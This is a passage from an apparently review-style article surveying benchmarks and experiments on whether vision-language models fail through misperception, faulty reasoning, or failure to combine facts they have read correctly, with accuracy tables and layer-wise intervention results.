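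*Caption This, Reason That* (2025) supports this more cautious reading. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better on visual reasoning tasks when its own captions replaced the images. When the model received both, the images seemed to weaken its reasoning, possibly because they competed for its attention. The only correct visual details in a model's own caption are ones it can extract, so the gain suggests that the model has trouble using visual facts as well as finding them.

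The models in the ARC-style study are also old, and ARC scores have since risen steeply. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original puzzles, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues, who created the test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. We cannot tell from this rise whether perception or reasoning had been the greater obstacle, partly because many systems receive ARC grids as text.

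### Errors that remain when the text is exact

If perception were the only problem, an exact description would remove nearly all the errors. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) built tasks that make this easy to check. In one, each card in an image lists an item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatibility with other items. The model must choose three of eight items that stay within the budgets and satisfy all the other rules. In another, each card shows a one-way link between two places and the cost of taking it, and the model must find the cheapest route. The correct route always has three links, but there may be up to sixteen cards. The table gives accuracy in percent on the largest version of each task.

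| Task | Model | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose three items | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 18.5 | 28.3 |
| Choose three items | Gemma-3-27B | 19.8 | 33.5 |
| Find the cheapest route | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.0 | 27.8 |
| Find the cheapest route | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.5 | 45.5 |
| Find the cheapest route | Gemma-3-4B | 13.3 | 43.0 |
| Find the cheapest route | Gemma-3-12B | 40.5 | 71.3 |

Replacing the images with correct descriptions helped most of the models, and it raised the two Gemma models' scores on the route task by about 30 points. But both large models still failed at least two thirds of the selection problems, although they had read every card correctly when shown the cards one at a time. The smallest Qwen model did worse with descriptions than with images. Perception clearly contributes to these errors, but the selection task would remain hard for these models even if they read every image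 perfectly.

### A ball, a seesaw and a missing calculation

The strongest recent evidence that reasoning is a source of the errors comes from physical prediction. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested 30 models on still, side-view images of contraptions. In each, a person labelled A pushes a ball, setting off a chain of three to five mechanisms such as ledges, pits, pendulums, seesaws and rows of dominoes. The question is always "Who dies if A pushes the ball?" A person dies if any moving object touches them, and a physics simulator determines the correct answer. Each image has a grid so that models can measure distances.

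The 854 scenes form 427 minimal pairs. The two scenes in a pair differ in one quantity, such as the width of a pit, by one to three small steps, and that difference changes the fate of exactly one person, whom Ferrara calls the deciding person. A model that predicts the same fate for this person in both scenes scores 50% on the deciding person, however well it describes the picture.

In one pair of scenes, a wooden ball drops into the bucket of a seesaw whose spikes hang over a person, C. In the first, the stone counterweight at the other end is 1.25 squares wide. The ball outweighs it, and the spikes come down and kill C. In the second, the counterweight is 1.50 squares wide, the seesaw stays still and C survives. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, got both scenes wrong, predicting that C would survive in the first and die in the second.

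Each scene also comes with a ladder of hints. Ferrara asked the question afresh at each rung and included all the hints up to that point:

- With no hint, the model gets the rules, the scene and the question.
- The nudge tells it to consider quantitative details that could change the outcome.
- The pointer identifies the deciding step, for example by asking whether the ball can outweigh the counterweight.
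- The calculation states what to work out and supplies the necessary numbers, but not the answer.

For the first seesaw scene, the calculation hint gives the ball's mass as about 0.47 and its landing point as 4.35 squares from the pivot, which multiply to a turning effect of about 2.04. The hint also gives the turning effect that holds the empty seesaw's arm up, about 1.85. The ball's effect is larger, so the arm goes down. With this hint, Claude Opus 5.5 got both scenes right.

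To check whether the models were misreading the pictures, Ferrara replaced the image with text giving the exact shape, material and position of every object. Three Claude models answered every version of 124 scenes. The table gives their accuracy on the deciding person, in percent.

| Model | Input | No hint | Nudge | Pointer | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | image | 59 | 60 | 65 | 91 |
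| Claude Opus 5.5 | text | 64 | 60 | 68 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | image | 58 | 60 | 73 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | text | 60 | 66 | 70 | 86 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | image | 57 | 59 | 59 | 82 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | text | 60 | 53 | 61 | 79 |

Without hints, replacing the image with exact text improved accuracy by at most 6 points, while the calculation improved it by 19 to 32. Ferrara told the models to reason step by step in every version, so the images are less likely to have made them answer too briefly. The result is good evidence that misread positions were not the main problem for these three models.

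The size of any benefit from text is less certain. When Ferrara ran Claude Opus 5.5 a second time on the same 124 images without hints, the model's accuracy on the deciding person rose from 59% to 67%. That change is larger than any of the gains from text, so random variation could hide a modest benefit.

Other frontier models also needed to be given the calculation. Without hints, the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were right about the deciding person at most 75% of the time and got both scenes in a pair fully right at most 40% of the time. With the calculation, frontier models were right about the deciding person 80% to 92% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra improved only from 75% to 80% on the full set, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 72% on scenes decided by a jump over a wall. The calculation gives the correct outcome for every scene, so the model must have made mistakes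 in applying it.

The calculation hint also supplies quantities that a still image cannot show, including the speed of a ball when it reaches a ledge and the turning effect of the empty seesaw, so the models may have lacked more than arithmetic. The text version omits these quantities too. Without the hint, a model has to notice which quantity matters, estimate the hidden values from the rules, and then calculate. The pointer, which helps with the first step, made little difference to two of the three Claude models. Ferrara did not measure how well models estimate the hidden values.

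Some smaller models could not use the calculation even when they had it. With the calculation, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50% on both images and text, the same as guessing. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 73% on images but only 56% on text, so the image seems to have helped that model.

### The weak stage depends on the task

Benchmarks that point to different causes need not contradict each other, since a model may see badly in one task and reason badly in another. Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, looked for the weak stage question by question, using three probes:

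- The seeing probe asks the model to draw a box around every instance of the object in question. For counting questions, the number of boxes has to match the true count.
- The thinking probe replaces the image with a correct, human-written description.
- The use probe compares answers to the same question about two images, usually an original and an edited copy.

Text replacement covers only the thinking probe. The use probe tests whether a model's answer changes when its own perception changes. For two images v and v′ and a question q, let A be the model's boxes and C its answer. Then:

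USE = P( C(v, q) ≠ C(v′, q) | the boxes A(v, q) and A(v′, q) differ )

On counting questions, the boxes for two images count as different if the number of boxes differs. The question is identical for both images, so a language prior would favour the same answer both times. A high score shows that the answers change when the boxes do, but not that they are correct.

The researchers then tried two remedies on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. One raised the number of visual tokens from at most 256 to between 1,024 and 2,560 for Qwen, with a similar increase for InternVL. The other replaced direct answering with a chain of thought, sampled it five times, and chose the final answer by vote. The table gives accuracy in percent on V* (questions about small objects in large photographs), MathVerse (geometry problems), and VLMs-are-Biased (counting questions about edited pictures of familiar things).

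| Task | Model | Neither | More visual tokens | Chain of thought | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects | Qwen | 59.2 | 82.7 | 58.1 | 82.7 |
| Small objects | InternVL | 52.9 | 69.6 | 48.7 | 51.8 |
| Geometry | Qwen | 54.1 | 56.2 | 72.5 | 75.0 |
| Geometry | InternVL | 58.0 | 61.7 | 66.5 | 60.6 |
| Edited pictures | Qwen | 4.2 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 10.8 |
| Edited pictures | InternVL | 7.8 | 10.5 | 8.7 | 3.9 |

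Replacing geometry diagrams with correct text did not help Qwen when it answered directly. It scored 49.5% from text and 54.1% from the diagrams. With a chain of thought, it scored 75.9% from text and 72.5% from the diagrams, so most of its errors on these problems were not caused by misreading the diagram. A chain of thought also helped more on geometry than additional visual tokens did. For small objects, additional visual tokens helped greatly and a chain of thought did not help.

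Qwen's own descriptions of the diagrams were a poor substitute for correct ones. With a chain of thought, it scored 60.3% when given its own descriptions, 12 points less than when given the diagrams. A researcher who relied on model-written descriptions would have mistaken missing details for bad reasoning.

To check the diagnosis, Ding and colleagues gave each question the remedy for its weak stage, then repeated the test with the remedies swapped. Qwen's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 58.6% on small objects and from 72.0% to 56.0% on geometry. The probes had therefore detected a real difference between the questions, although the researchers used the answer key to decide which stage was weak.

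The seeing probe is less reliable for InternVL, which drew a correct box for only 0.5% of the small-object questions but answered 53% of them correctly. It answered 35% correctly without any image, so some of its correct answers must have depended on the image. InternVL may have seen objects that it could not box accurately, in which case the probe overstates how often it failed to see them.

### Answers that ignore what the model located

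Neither remedy helped much with the edited pictures. For a picture of a pig with an extra leg, Qwen's boxes matched the edit, but it answered with the usual number of legs. Replacing the image with text is uninformative here because the description states the number of legs, and both models answered correctly from it every time.

Qwen's most common problem on these pictures was still perceptual. It drew the wrong number of boxes and answered incorrectly on 69.3% of the questions. On another 26.5%, it drew the right number of boxes and could answer from text, but answered incorrectly from the image. Its boxes and answer were both correct on only 2.1%, so when its boxes were right, its answer was wrong about 93% of the time. Answering incorrectly despite correct boxes resembles a composition failure, which Wang, Dong and colleagues test for on charts and CLEVR scenes, but here a strong language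 prior favours one wrong answer.

The use probe showed the same problem. When Qwen's boxes differed between an edited picture and its original, its direct answer changed only 10.9% of the time. For ordinary photographs with an object edited out, its answer changed 92.2% of the time. So the model usually uses what it detects in ordinary photographs, but often fails to when the image contradicts something familiar.

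Qwen gave the familiar count for 75.9% of the questions when it saw the edited pictures, but for only 16.6% when Ding and colleagues replaced them with a plain grey image. Seeing something that looked like a pig apparently triggered the usual answer about pigs. A common check for language priors would have missed this, because Qwen changed 94.6% of its answers when the pictures were replaced, which seems to show that it was using them.

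Giving Qwen its own boxes before asking the question made its answers follow them much more often. Its use score on the edited pictures rose from 10.9% to 60.9%, and its accuracy at the higher number of visual tokens rose from 8.1% to 29.8%. InternVL's use score also rose, but its accuracy fell from 10.5% to 7.2% because its boxes were usually wrong.

Wrong boxes also made Qwen less accurate. In some photographs, it drew a box where an object had been before the editor removed it. Qwen correctly identified the object as absent in 46.7% of these cases when it answered directly, but in none of them when it received its own boxes first.

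## Can a model see the facts and solve the problem but still answer wrongly?

The edited pictures of familiar things could not show composition failures clearly, because a language prior favoured the wrong answers. Charts and CLEVR scenes are a cleaner test, because a model cannot infer the height of a bar or the number of red cubes in a picture from general knowledge. Wang and colleagues used both to measure composition failures with a method they call StateLens.

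### Facts first, then the question

StateLens starts from visual facts and builds questions on them, whereas most datasets start from a question and leave someone to work out which visual facts it depends on. Its chart questions are built from ChartQA, an existing dataset that supplies both a source table and a separate annotation for each chart. A program kept only the values on which the two sources agreed, picked two per chart, and wrote three questions about them: which is larger, what their difference is, and what their sum is. The 359 test charts produced 1,077 questions.

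For CLEVR, the program recomputed the answer to every counting question from the scene graph and dropped the questions where its answer differed from the official one. It then used the same three operations to join two counting questions about the same picture.

Suppose a chart has one bar at 37 and another at 52, and the question asks for their sum. In the Extract call, the model has to report both values from the chart. In Solve, it gets only the question and those two values, and has to answer 89. In Direct, it has to answer 89 from the chart without writing down either value. If the model passes Extract and Solve but answers 79 in Direct, that is a composition failure. The two values are certain to be enough to answer the question because the program chose them before writing it. They are also easy to mark exactly, unlike a free-form description of a chart.

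### Why average scores cannot settle the matter

On the chart questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 81.1% on Extract, 86.8% on Solve and 63.5% on Direct. These averages suggest that something goes wrong when the model has to combine extracting and solving, but they don't show whether it made the three kinds of error on the same questions.

Extract failed on 18.9% of the questions and Solve on 13.2%. Even if those failures never overlapped, they would cover only 32.1% of the questions. Direct failed on 36.5%, so at least 36.5 − 32.1 = 4.4% of the questions must be composition failures.

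For the highest possible number, suppose that every Direct error fell on a question where Extract and Solve both succeeded. There is room for this, because both must have succeeded on at least 67.9% of the questions. Composition failures could then make up the full 36.5%. If Ē, S̄ and D̄ are the three average scores and ρ is the proportion of questions that are composition failures, the general rule is:

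max(0, Ē + S̄ − D̄ − 1) ≤ ρ ≤ min(Ē, S̄, 1 − D̄)

The range from 4.4% to 36.5% is too wide to be useful, so the results have to be matched question by question. The table shows how many of the 1,077 questions fell into each group.

| | Direct right | Direct wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extract and Solve both right | 612 | 158 |
| Only Extract right | 12 | 91 |
| Only Solve right | 59 | 106 |
| Neither right | 1 | 38 |

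The 158 composition failures are 14.7% of all questions. Qwen's Direct answers were wrong on 20.5% of the questions where Extract and Solve both succeeded, and on 77% of the rest. Failure at Extract or Solve was therefore still a strong sign that the Direct answer would be wrong.

The model also answered 72 questions correctly in Direct after failing at least one of the other calls. For example, a model that reads 37 as 38 fails Extract but can still correctly identify which bar is taller.

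### How common composition failures are

Wang and colleagues tested five open models, each with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, on charts and two of them on CLEVR. All figures in the table are percentages. The last two columns give composition failures as a share of all Direct errors and as a share of the questions on which Extract and Solve both succeeded.

| Images | Model | Extract | Solve | Direct | Share of Direct errors | Failure rate when both succeed |
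|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.1 | 86.8 | 63.5 | 40.2 | 20.5 |
| Charts | Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 99.5 | 65.6 | 72.4 | 28.4 |
| Charts | Molmo2-O-7B | 75.5 | 94.3 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 38.2 |
| Charts | InternVL3.5-8B | 90.3 | 97.6 | 66.6 | 75.6 | 28.7 |
| Charts | MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 77.2 | 98.1 | 61.6 | 56.5 | 28.8 |
| CLEVR | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3 | 94.5 | 37.5 | 46.1 | 54.2 |
| CLEVR | Molmo2-O-7B | 20.9 | 99.0 | 32.4 | 17.7 | 57.7 |

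On charts, composition failures were the largest group of errors for every model. On CLEVR, the largest group was extraction failures, which made up 49% of Qwen's errors and 82% of Molmo's. The models had little trouble comparing or adding two counts once they had them, but much more trouble getting both counts right.

When Extract and Solve both succeeded on a CLEVR question, Molmo still answered wrongly at a rate of 57.7%. These composition failures had a share of only 17.7% of its errors, because Extract and Solve both succeeded on just 21% of the questions. A low share therefore doesn't show that a model combines facts well, so the last two columns need to be read separately.

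Both models failed more often on CLEVR than on charts, probably because each CLEVR count already takes several operations. The model has to find two groups, count both and combine the totals before writing its first word, whereas on a chart it only has to read off two bars.

The researchers also built 1,306 harder questions of four kinds, called Mixture. Some combine three chart values, as in (a + b) − c. Others require finding the series that is highest at one point on a chart and giving its value at another point. The other two kinds use CLEVR scenes. One asks which of three groups has the middle count, and the other asks which colours two groups share or do not share. Of the questions where Extract and Solve both succeeded, Direct failed on 55.6% for Qwen2.5, 14.4% for Qwen3.5 and 72.4% for Molmo.

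Qwen3.5 had a lower rate of composition failures because it wrote short calculations on the arithmetic and lookup questions, even though the prompt called for a direct answer. It had no composition failures on those questions, but it failed 47 of 62 times on the middle-count questions. This suggests that the newer model had not generally learned to combine facts without writing out the steps.

### Is it only the prompt?

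A composition failure compares three different prompts, and any difference between them could produce a gap. Wang and colleagues checked several possibilities.

Strict marking accounts for a small part of these failures. Accepting correct answers surrounded by extra text lowered Molmo's failure rate on charts from 38.2% to 34.0%. Rewording all three prompts gave rates of 34.5% and 30.2% for Molmo, and left MiniCPM's between 27.6% and 28.8%. The answer format may matter more for Qwen2.5, which may have had trouble using the required answers to comparison questions, "FIRST", "SECOND" or "EQUAL". It got about half of the comparisons wrong in Direct but only 29% of the sums, although saying which of two bars is taller ought to be easier than adding their values.

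Sun and colleagues found that most models skipped their working when a problem was presented as an image, so the image itself might also have contributed to wrong answers. But when Wang and colleagues kept the chart in the input during Solve, along with the necessary values in writing, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points for Qwen2.5 and 2.2 points for Molmo.

Telling the models to find the values first, without writing them down, did not help. Accuracy rose by one point for Qwen3.5 and dropped for the other four models. InternVL's score fell from 66.6% to 11.6%, mainly because it stopped following the answer format.

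Passing the values on in writing worked much better. The researchers put each model's Extract output into its own Solve prompt, without any training. Accuracy on charts rose by 11.6 to 25 points over Direct, with Qwen3.5 going from 65.6% to 90.6%. This procedure necessarily fixes every composition failure, since those are defined as cases where the model extracts the right values and solves correctly from them. The overall gain is more informative because the procedure could also have broken correct answers. The gain also makes chance an unlikely explanation for the failures. If the models handled the facts as reliably in Direct as in the separate calls, and their answers only varied from one call to the next, the two methods should have scored about the same.

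### Training a model to write the facts

To find out what repairs composition failures, Wang and colleagues trained each model to answer in six ways. The questions and correct answers were the same in every version, and only the text around the answer differed, as the table shows for the bars at 37 and 52.

| Version | What the model learned to write |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 89 |
| Placeholder first | a meaningless "X", then 89 |
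| Facts after | 89, then 37 and 52 |
| Facts before, as a list | 37 and 52, then 89 |
| Facts before, as a sentence | a sentence giving both values, then 89 |
| Facts and derivation | the same sentence, then 37 + 52 = 89, then 89 |

The placeholder tests whether writing any text before answering helps. Writing the facts after the answer, where they can't influence it, tests whether practice in reading the values is enough.

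The training changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the language model. The image encoder, the merger and the original language weights stayed the same. The next table gives accuracy in percent for two of the models after training.

| Questions | Model | Answer only | Placeholder first | Facts after | Facts before, as a list | Facts and derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
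| Charts | Qwen2.5 | 86.1 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 92.0 | 92.5 |
| Charts | Molmo | 77.9 | 75.9 | 80.4 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| Mixture | Qwen2.5 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 67.5 | 88.8 | 93.3 |
| Mixture | Molmo | 50.5 | 48.6 | 57.4 | 81.6 | 86.3 |
| CLEVR | Qwen2.5 | 93.7 | 92.9 | 93.5 | 95.4 | not tested |
| CLEVR | Molmo | 87.7 | 86.8 | 90.6 | 92.0 | not tested |

The placeholder did not help, and facts after the answer usually made little difference. Facts before the answer helped every model, and it hardly mattered whether they were written as a list or a sentence. The benefit therefore depended on the position of the facts, since the version with facts after the answer had trained on the same values.

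On the charts and Mixture questions, the models that wrote facts first correctly answered 90.2% to 99.6% of the questions that had been composition failures. Answer-only training repaired 59% to 89% of them, so most of these failures could be fixed without written facts. On CLEVR, answer-only training repaired 95% of Qwen2.5's composition failures, compared with 97% for the version that listed the counts first. Some of this training may only have taught the models the answer format.

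Answer-only training also caused more new errors. Depending on the model and the questions, between 19 and 167 answers that had been right before training became wrong, compared with at most 20 for the versions with facts first.

Writing out the derivation as well as the facts helped mainly on arithmetic questions with three values. Qwen2.5 scored 32% on these after answer-only training, 68% when it wrote the facts first, and 84% when it also wrote the derivation. On the other kinds of Mixture question, adding the derivation changed accuracy by between −2.8 and +1.9 points and made responses roughly twice as long as a plain list of the facts. This fits the idea that each written step replaces one the model would otherwise do silently. The model can add two known numbers silently, but it often fails at a chain of two operations. Qwen2.5 got 48 of 245 three-value questions wrong after listing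 all three values correctly, but only 7 of 962 ordinary chart questions.

### What the frozen encoder shows

Answer-only training with the image encoder frozen raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on the CLEVR questions from 37.5% to 93.7%. The encoder's output therefore already contained enough information to answer most of these questions, but the language model failed to use it before this training.

After training to write the counts before the answer, Qwen2.5 listed both counts correctly on 94% of the questions, up from 56%, and Molmo did so on 88%, up from 21%. Most of the extraction failures on CLEVR were therefore failures to get counts from information the encoder had already supplied, rather than failures to see in the strict sense.

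The rise in final accuracy does not show what the language layers learned. They may have become better at finding the objects each phrase describes, counting them, retaining one count while working out the other, or combining the two counts. They may also have learned to use clues in the wording, such as the tendency of longer descriptions to fit fewer objects. Training a version without the images would show how much such clues contribute, though they could hardly account for a score of 93.7% on their own.

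The result also does not show that the model learned a general skill, because its training questions used the same templates and operations as the test questions and were about the same kind of plain solids. An encoder that captures ten well-separated objects may still lose information about small or crowded ones in a photograph, and training the language layers could not recover it.

### Right answers from wrong facts

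When a model writes down its facts, a reader can check them and sometimes finds errors even though the final answer is right. On charts, 2.7% to 6.3% of correct answers had such errors, depending on the model and the form of the facts. On the Mixture questions, 6.9% to 18.2% did.

In most of these cases, the model probably did not ignore what it wrote. On the middle-count questions, Qwen2.5 wrote at least one wrong count in 86 cases and still picked the correct group in 72 of them. Its answer always agreed with its own counts, and in those 72 cases the errors were not large enough to change which group was in the middle. On CLEVR, Qwen2.5 listed both counts correctly in 31,651 cases and answered all of them correctly. Its remaining errors there all came with a wrong count.

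In a benchmark, a correct answer is weak evidence of correct perception when small mistakes may not change the answer. For example, a miscount makes a sum wrong but may leave a comparison or ranking correct. Writing out a derivation did not reliably reduce mistakes in perception. On the Mixture questions, Qwen2.5 got more facts wrong when it also wrote a derivation (16%) than when it wrote the facts alone (14%), although its answers were more often right.

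### When written reasoning does harm

Writing facts down repairs many errors, but requiring it for every question can make a model less accurate. On the original ChartQA test, Qwen3.5 scored 86.7% with short direct answers, but 71.4% when Wang and colleagues told it to state the relevant values and calculate from them. Writing the facts down corrected 131 wrong answers but made 513 right ones wrong. The model had no special training in writing facts, and many ChartQA questions need only a single value, so there was less to gain from intermediate steps.

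The researchers' solution is a trained answer selector called Parallax. The model answers each question twice, once directly and once with written reasoning, and Parallax chooses between the answers if both are valid but different. This happened on 693 of the 2,500 questions. Parallax receives the image, the question, both answers and a label marking which one came from reasoning, but not the reasoning itself. It corrected 125 of the wrong direct answers and replaced only 6 right ones with wrong ones, which raised accuracy to 91.4%.

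On the constructed chart questions, the same selector raised Qwen3.5's accuracy from 65.7% to 91.3% without further training, and it corrected 256 of the model's 268 composition failures. Feeding the model's own Extract output into Solve gave slightly lower accuracy, 90.6%. Parallax can also be used without knowing in advance which facts a question requires.

Wang and colleagues say the selector verifies answers against the image, but their own checks only partly support this. Without the image, the selector still corrected 127 errors and changed 37 right answers to wrong ones. Without the question, it corrected 125 and spoiled 34. When the researchers put the label on the wrong answer, it corrected only 16. The selector seems to identify most good corrections from the pair of answers and the label, and to use the image mainly to avoid replacing direct answers that were already right.

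### Questions that people wrote

Constructed questions always require two known facts and a fixed operation, but real questions may not. Wang and colleagues therefore annotated 443 human-written ChartQA questions with the facts each one requires. Composition failures were much rarer on these than on the constructed questions, making up 23% of Qwen2.5's Direct errors and 13% of Molmo's. When both separate calls succeeded, Qwen2.5 still failed 10% of the time and Molmo 12%.

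These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. On the human-written questions, the Direct prompt let the models write calculations, which would have prevented many composition failures, and the marking accepted numerical answers that were off by up to 5%. Extract also became harder. For a question about the highest bar, a model had to list every bar that might be the highest, with its label and value. Qwen2.5 passed Extract on 245 questions but answered 356 correctly in Direct, so many of the questions could not be used to test for composition failures. Qwen2.5 had only 20 composition failures and Molmo had 11, which is enough to show that such failures happen on ordinary questions but gives only a rough idea of how often.

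### Geometry problems and models that reason at length

StateLens covers small open models and mostly doesn't let them write intermediate steps. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models and let them reason in writing. Its benchmark, MathLens, has 926 geometry problems, each built from a formal list of facts such as "these two segments are equal". A program used each list to produce a diagram, an equivalent description in words, and about seven short questions (probes) that check whether a model can read each fact from the diagram.

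If a model gets every probe right and solves the problem from the description but fails with the diagram, the error counts as "multimodal-specific", which is nearly the same as a composition failure. Chung and colleagues compared models before and after training for visual reasoning, and found that these errors made up a growing share of the total as perception and reasoning improved. Part of that growth is inevitable, because removing other errors makes the remaining ones a larger share. But some problems also moved into the category, because a model that had failed both the probes and the description version of the problem learned to pass both and still got the original wrong.

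The table gives accuracy in percent for three larger models, all of which reasoned before answering.

| Model | Description in words | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 74.5 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.3 | 72.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 84.1 | 64.4 |

Each of them lost 10 to 20 points when it had to use the diagram. As with the StateLens averages, the cause can't be determined from the loss alone. On the probes, o3 scored between 93% and 100% depending on the type of fact. If it reads each fact correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all seven right about 70% of the time, so misreading could account for the whole loss. Matching results problem by problem separates the causes, though less exactly than in StateLens. Each probe has only two options, so a model that guesses on two facts passes both a quarter of the time. Chung and colleagues also acknowledge that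 their category can include trouble locating the relevant part of a diagram.

An earlier study, *Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025), found a similar gap with much simpler material. The researchers gave four small open models facts such as "Bob is curious" as text, speech or a simple diagram, along with written rules such as "Curious people are purple". The models recognized the facts reliably in every form and reasoned well when everything was in text. They did worse when they had to recognize and reason in one response, and a prompt that split the work into two steps recovered most of the loss. When the researchers spread a chain of facts across text, speech and image, accuracy was 7 to 13 points lower than when they gave only the last fact. But the last fact was enough to answer the question, so the models may have been distracted by the other facts rather than unable to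 connect them.

### Evidence that larger models see but do not use

In the card-selection problems that Dai and colleagues built, a model can read every card correctly and still choose the wrong ones. A model might read a card correctly on its own but misread it among seven others, so the researchers also asked about every card while showing the full set. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered all of these questions correctly for 362 of 400 sets, but made a valid selection in only 5.8% of those 362.

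Qwen2.5-VL-7B could also find the cards. When the prompt described the three correct cards and asked only for their labels, it got 97.5% right, compared with 12.3% when it had to work out the selection itself. It succeeded 95% of the time with only the rules about colour and type, 50% with only the budgets, and 13% with all the rules. The first two figures are inflated because dropping rules makes more selections valid. Since even the 27- and 32-billion-parameter models failed most of these problems when given exact text, StateLens would count many of the errors as solving failures, not composition failures.

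*Seeing is not Enough* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including the commercial models GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro, on ambiguous questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs with several cars. A response counted as correct if it listed the possibilities or asked which car the user meant. On 457 such questions, the models gave a single answer at least 95.8% of the time.

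The next table gives the percentage of correct responses for three of the models under four prompts. The marks are labels drawn on the image to point out the candidate objects.

| Model | Question only | List the candidates first | Marks on the image | Marks, then inspect, judge and decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 45.1 | 0.7 | 88.8 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 |
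| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.0 | 89.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 |

Making the candidate objects easier to see barely improved the answers from GPT-5.4-mini and Mistral. Many responses listed several cars and then gave the colour of only one. A structured prompt corrected most of these responses without making the models less likely to give a direct answer when a photograph had only one candidate.

This is good evidence that the models had seen the other cars, but weaker evidence that they could not use what they saw. A person who hears "What color is the car?" may well assume that the speaker means the most prominent one. The structured prompt told the models to judge whether the evidence picked out a single object, so it may have changed how they interpreted the task. An ambiguous question also requires no computation, only a decision about whether to answer, whereas every question in StateLens has one correct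 answer that the model has to compute.

The same structured approach was less dependable on other tasks. On 100 true-or-false claims about spatial relations, it raised Gemini's accuracy from 44% to 87% but lowered Mistral's from 73% to 70%. Gemini's starting score was below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may have come from a clearer answer format. In another test, the models had to identify the stage of a physical change from a photograph. Their average accuracy rose from 27% to 80% when the prompt specified which two stages the photograph fell between and what to look for. More than half of that gain came from narrowing the choice to two stages.

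## Where inside the network do multi-step questions fail?

Comparing a model's answers under different prompts can show that something goes wrong between seeing and answering, but not where. To investigate where, researchers with access to the model's internals can disturb only one part of the computation and measure how the answer changes.

### Two routes and three ways to block them

Information about an object reaches the answer through attention and feedforward processing. Attention can carry it from the object's visual tokens to the position where the answer starts, either directly or through other tokens. Feedforward processing, which works within each token, can change the object's tokens before other tokens attend to them, or turn the information at the answer position into a word.

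Gupta and colleagues tested both routes on GQA questions, using the programs and scene graphs to locate the objects that each question depends on. They disturbed one layer at a time in three ways:

- Averaging replaces the numbers at the object's tokens with the average over all visual tokens in that layer. This removes what is specific to the object but keeps the values in a range that the network normally handles.
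- Attention blocking stops the answer position from attending to the object's tokens, and scales up its attention to everything else to compensate.
- Feedforward knockout sets the feedforward output to zero, either at the object's tokens or at the answer position.

For an image I and a question q with the correct answer a, the effect of an intervention at layer ℓ is:

Δ(ℓ) = log p(a | I, q) − log p(a | I, q, intervention at ℓ)

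A positive value means the correct answer became less probable, so the disturbed part had been supporting it. A value of 0.69 means the answer's probability halved. For each question, the researchers recorded the largest value across the model's 36 layers.

This measure can show that the network used a particular part, at a particular layer, to support the correct answer. It cannot show what led the model to a wrong answer, because it is always computed for the correct answer, even when the model gave a different one. Blocking attention also doesn't stop information from travelling indirectly through other tokens.

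### Seven operations and four types of failure

Gupta and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 500 questions for each of seven operations. *Select* finds an object, *relate* finds one through its relation to another, and *filter* narrows a set by an attribute. *Query* reads an attribute, *verify* checks a property or relation, *exist* checks whether something is present, and *choose* picks between alternatives.

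In the table, accuracy is in percent, and the two "loss" columns give the mean effect of averaging out the object. The last three columns compare right and wrong answers using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values. A positive d means the intervention did more damage on questions the model had answered correctly. The feedforward column is for the answer position.

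| Operation | Accuracy | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | d, averaging | d, attention | d, feedforward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| relate | 44.8 | 0.89 | 1.12 | −0.17 | −0.32 | −0.17 |
| select | 60.4 | 0.98 | 0.49 | +0.75 | −0.19 | −0.80 |
| query | 67.4 | 0.92 | 0.76 | +0.15 | −0.02 | +0.33 |
| exist | 82.5 | 1.15 | 0.78 | +0.30 | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| verify | 86.4 | 1.13 | 1.00 | +0.12 | +0.05 | −0.71 |
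| choose | 89.4 | 0.31 | 0.28 | +0.08 | +0.10 | −0.13 |
| filter | 90.0 | 0.21 | 0.22 | −0.01 | +0.07 | −0.06 |

The researchers used these patterns to distinguish four types of failure, and they call the *select* errors grounding failures. Averaging out the object typically divided the correct answer's probability by 2.7 when the model was right, but by only 1.6 when it was wrong. Apparently, the model had not come to rely on the object in the questions it got wrong.

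*Relate* errors, which the researchers call reasoning failures, show the opposite pattern, with a larger loss when the model was wrong. The difference was largest when they blocked direct attention in layers 28 to 35, near the end of the network. They conclude that the model finds the object but keeps attending to its appearance instead of working out the relation.

For *verify*, *query* and *exist*, the object mattered a great deal whether or not the model was right. Feedforward knockout at the answer position separated right from wrong answers better, particularly for *verify*, so the researchers place these failures at the point where the model turns the information it has gathered into an answer. They call them attribute extraction failures, though the patterns differ by question type. Knockout did more damage to wrong answers on *verify* but to right answers on *query*, and *exist* errors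 had no single dominant location.

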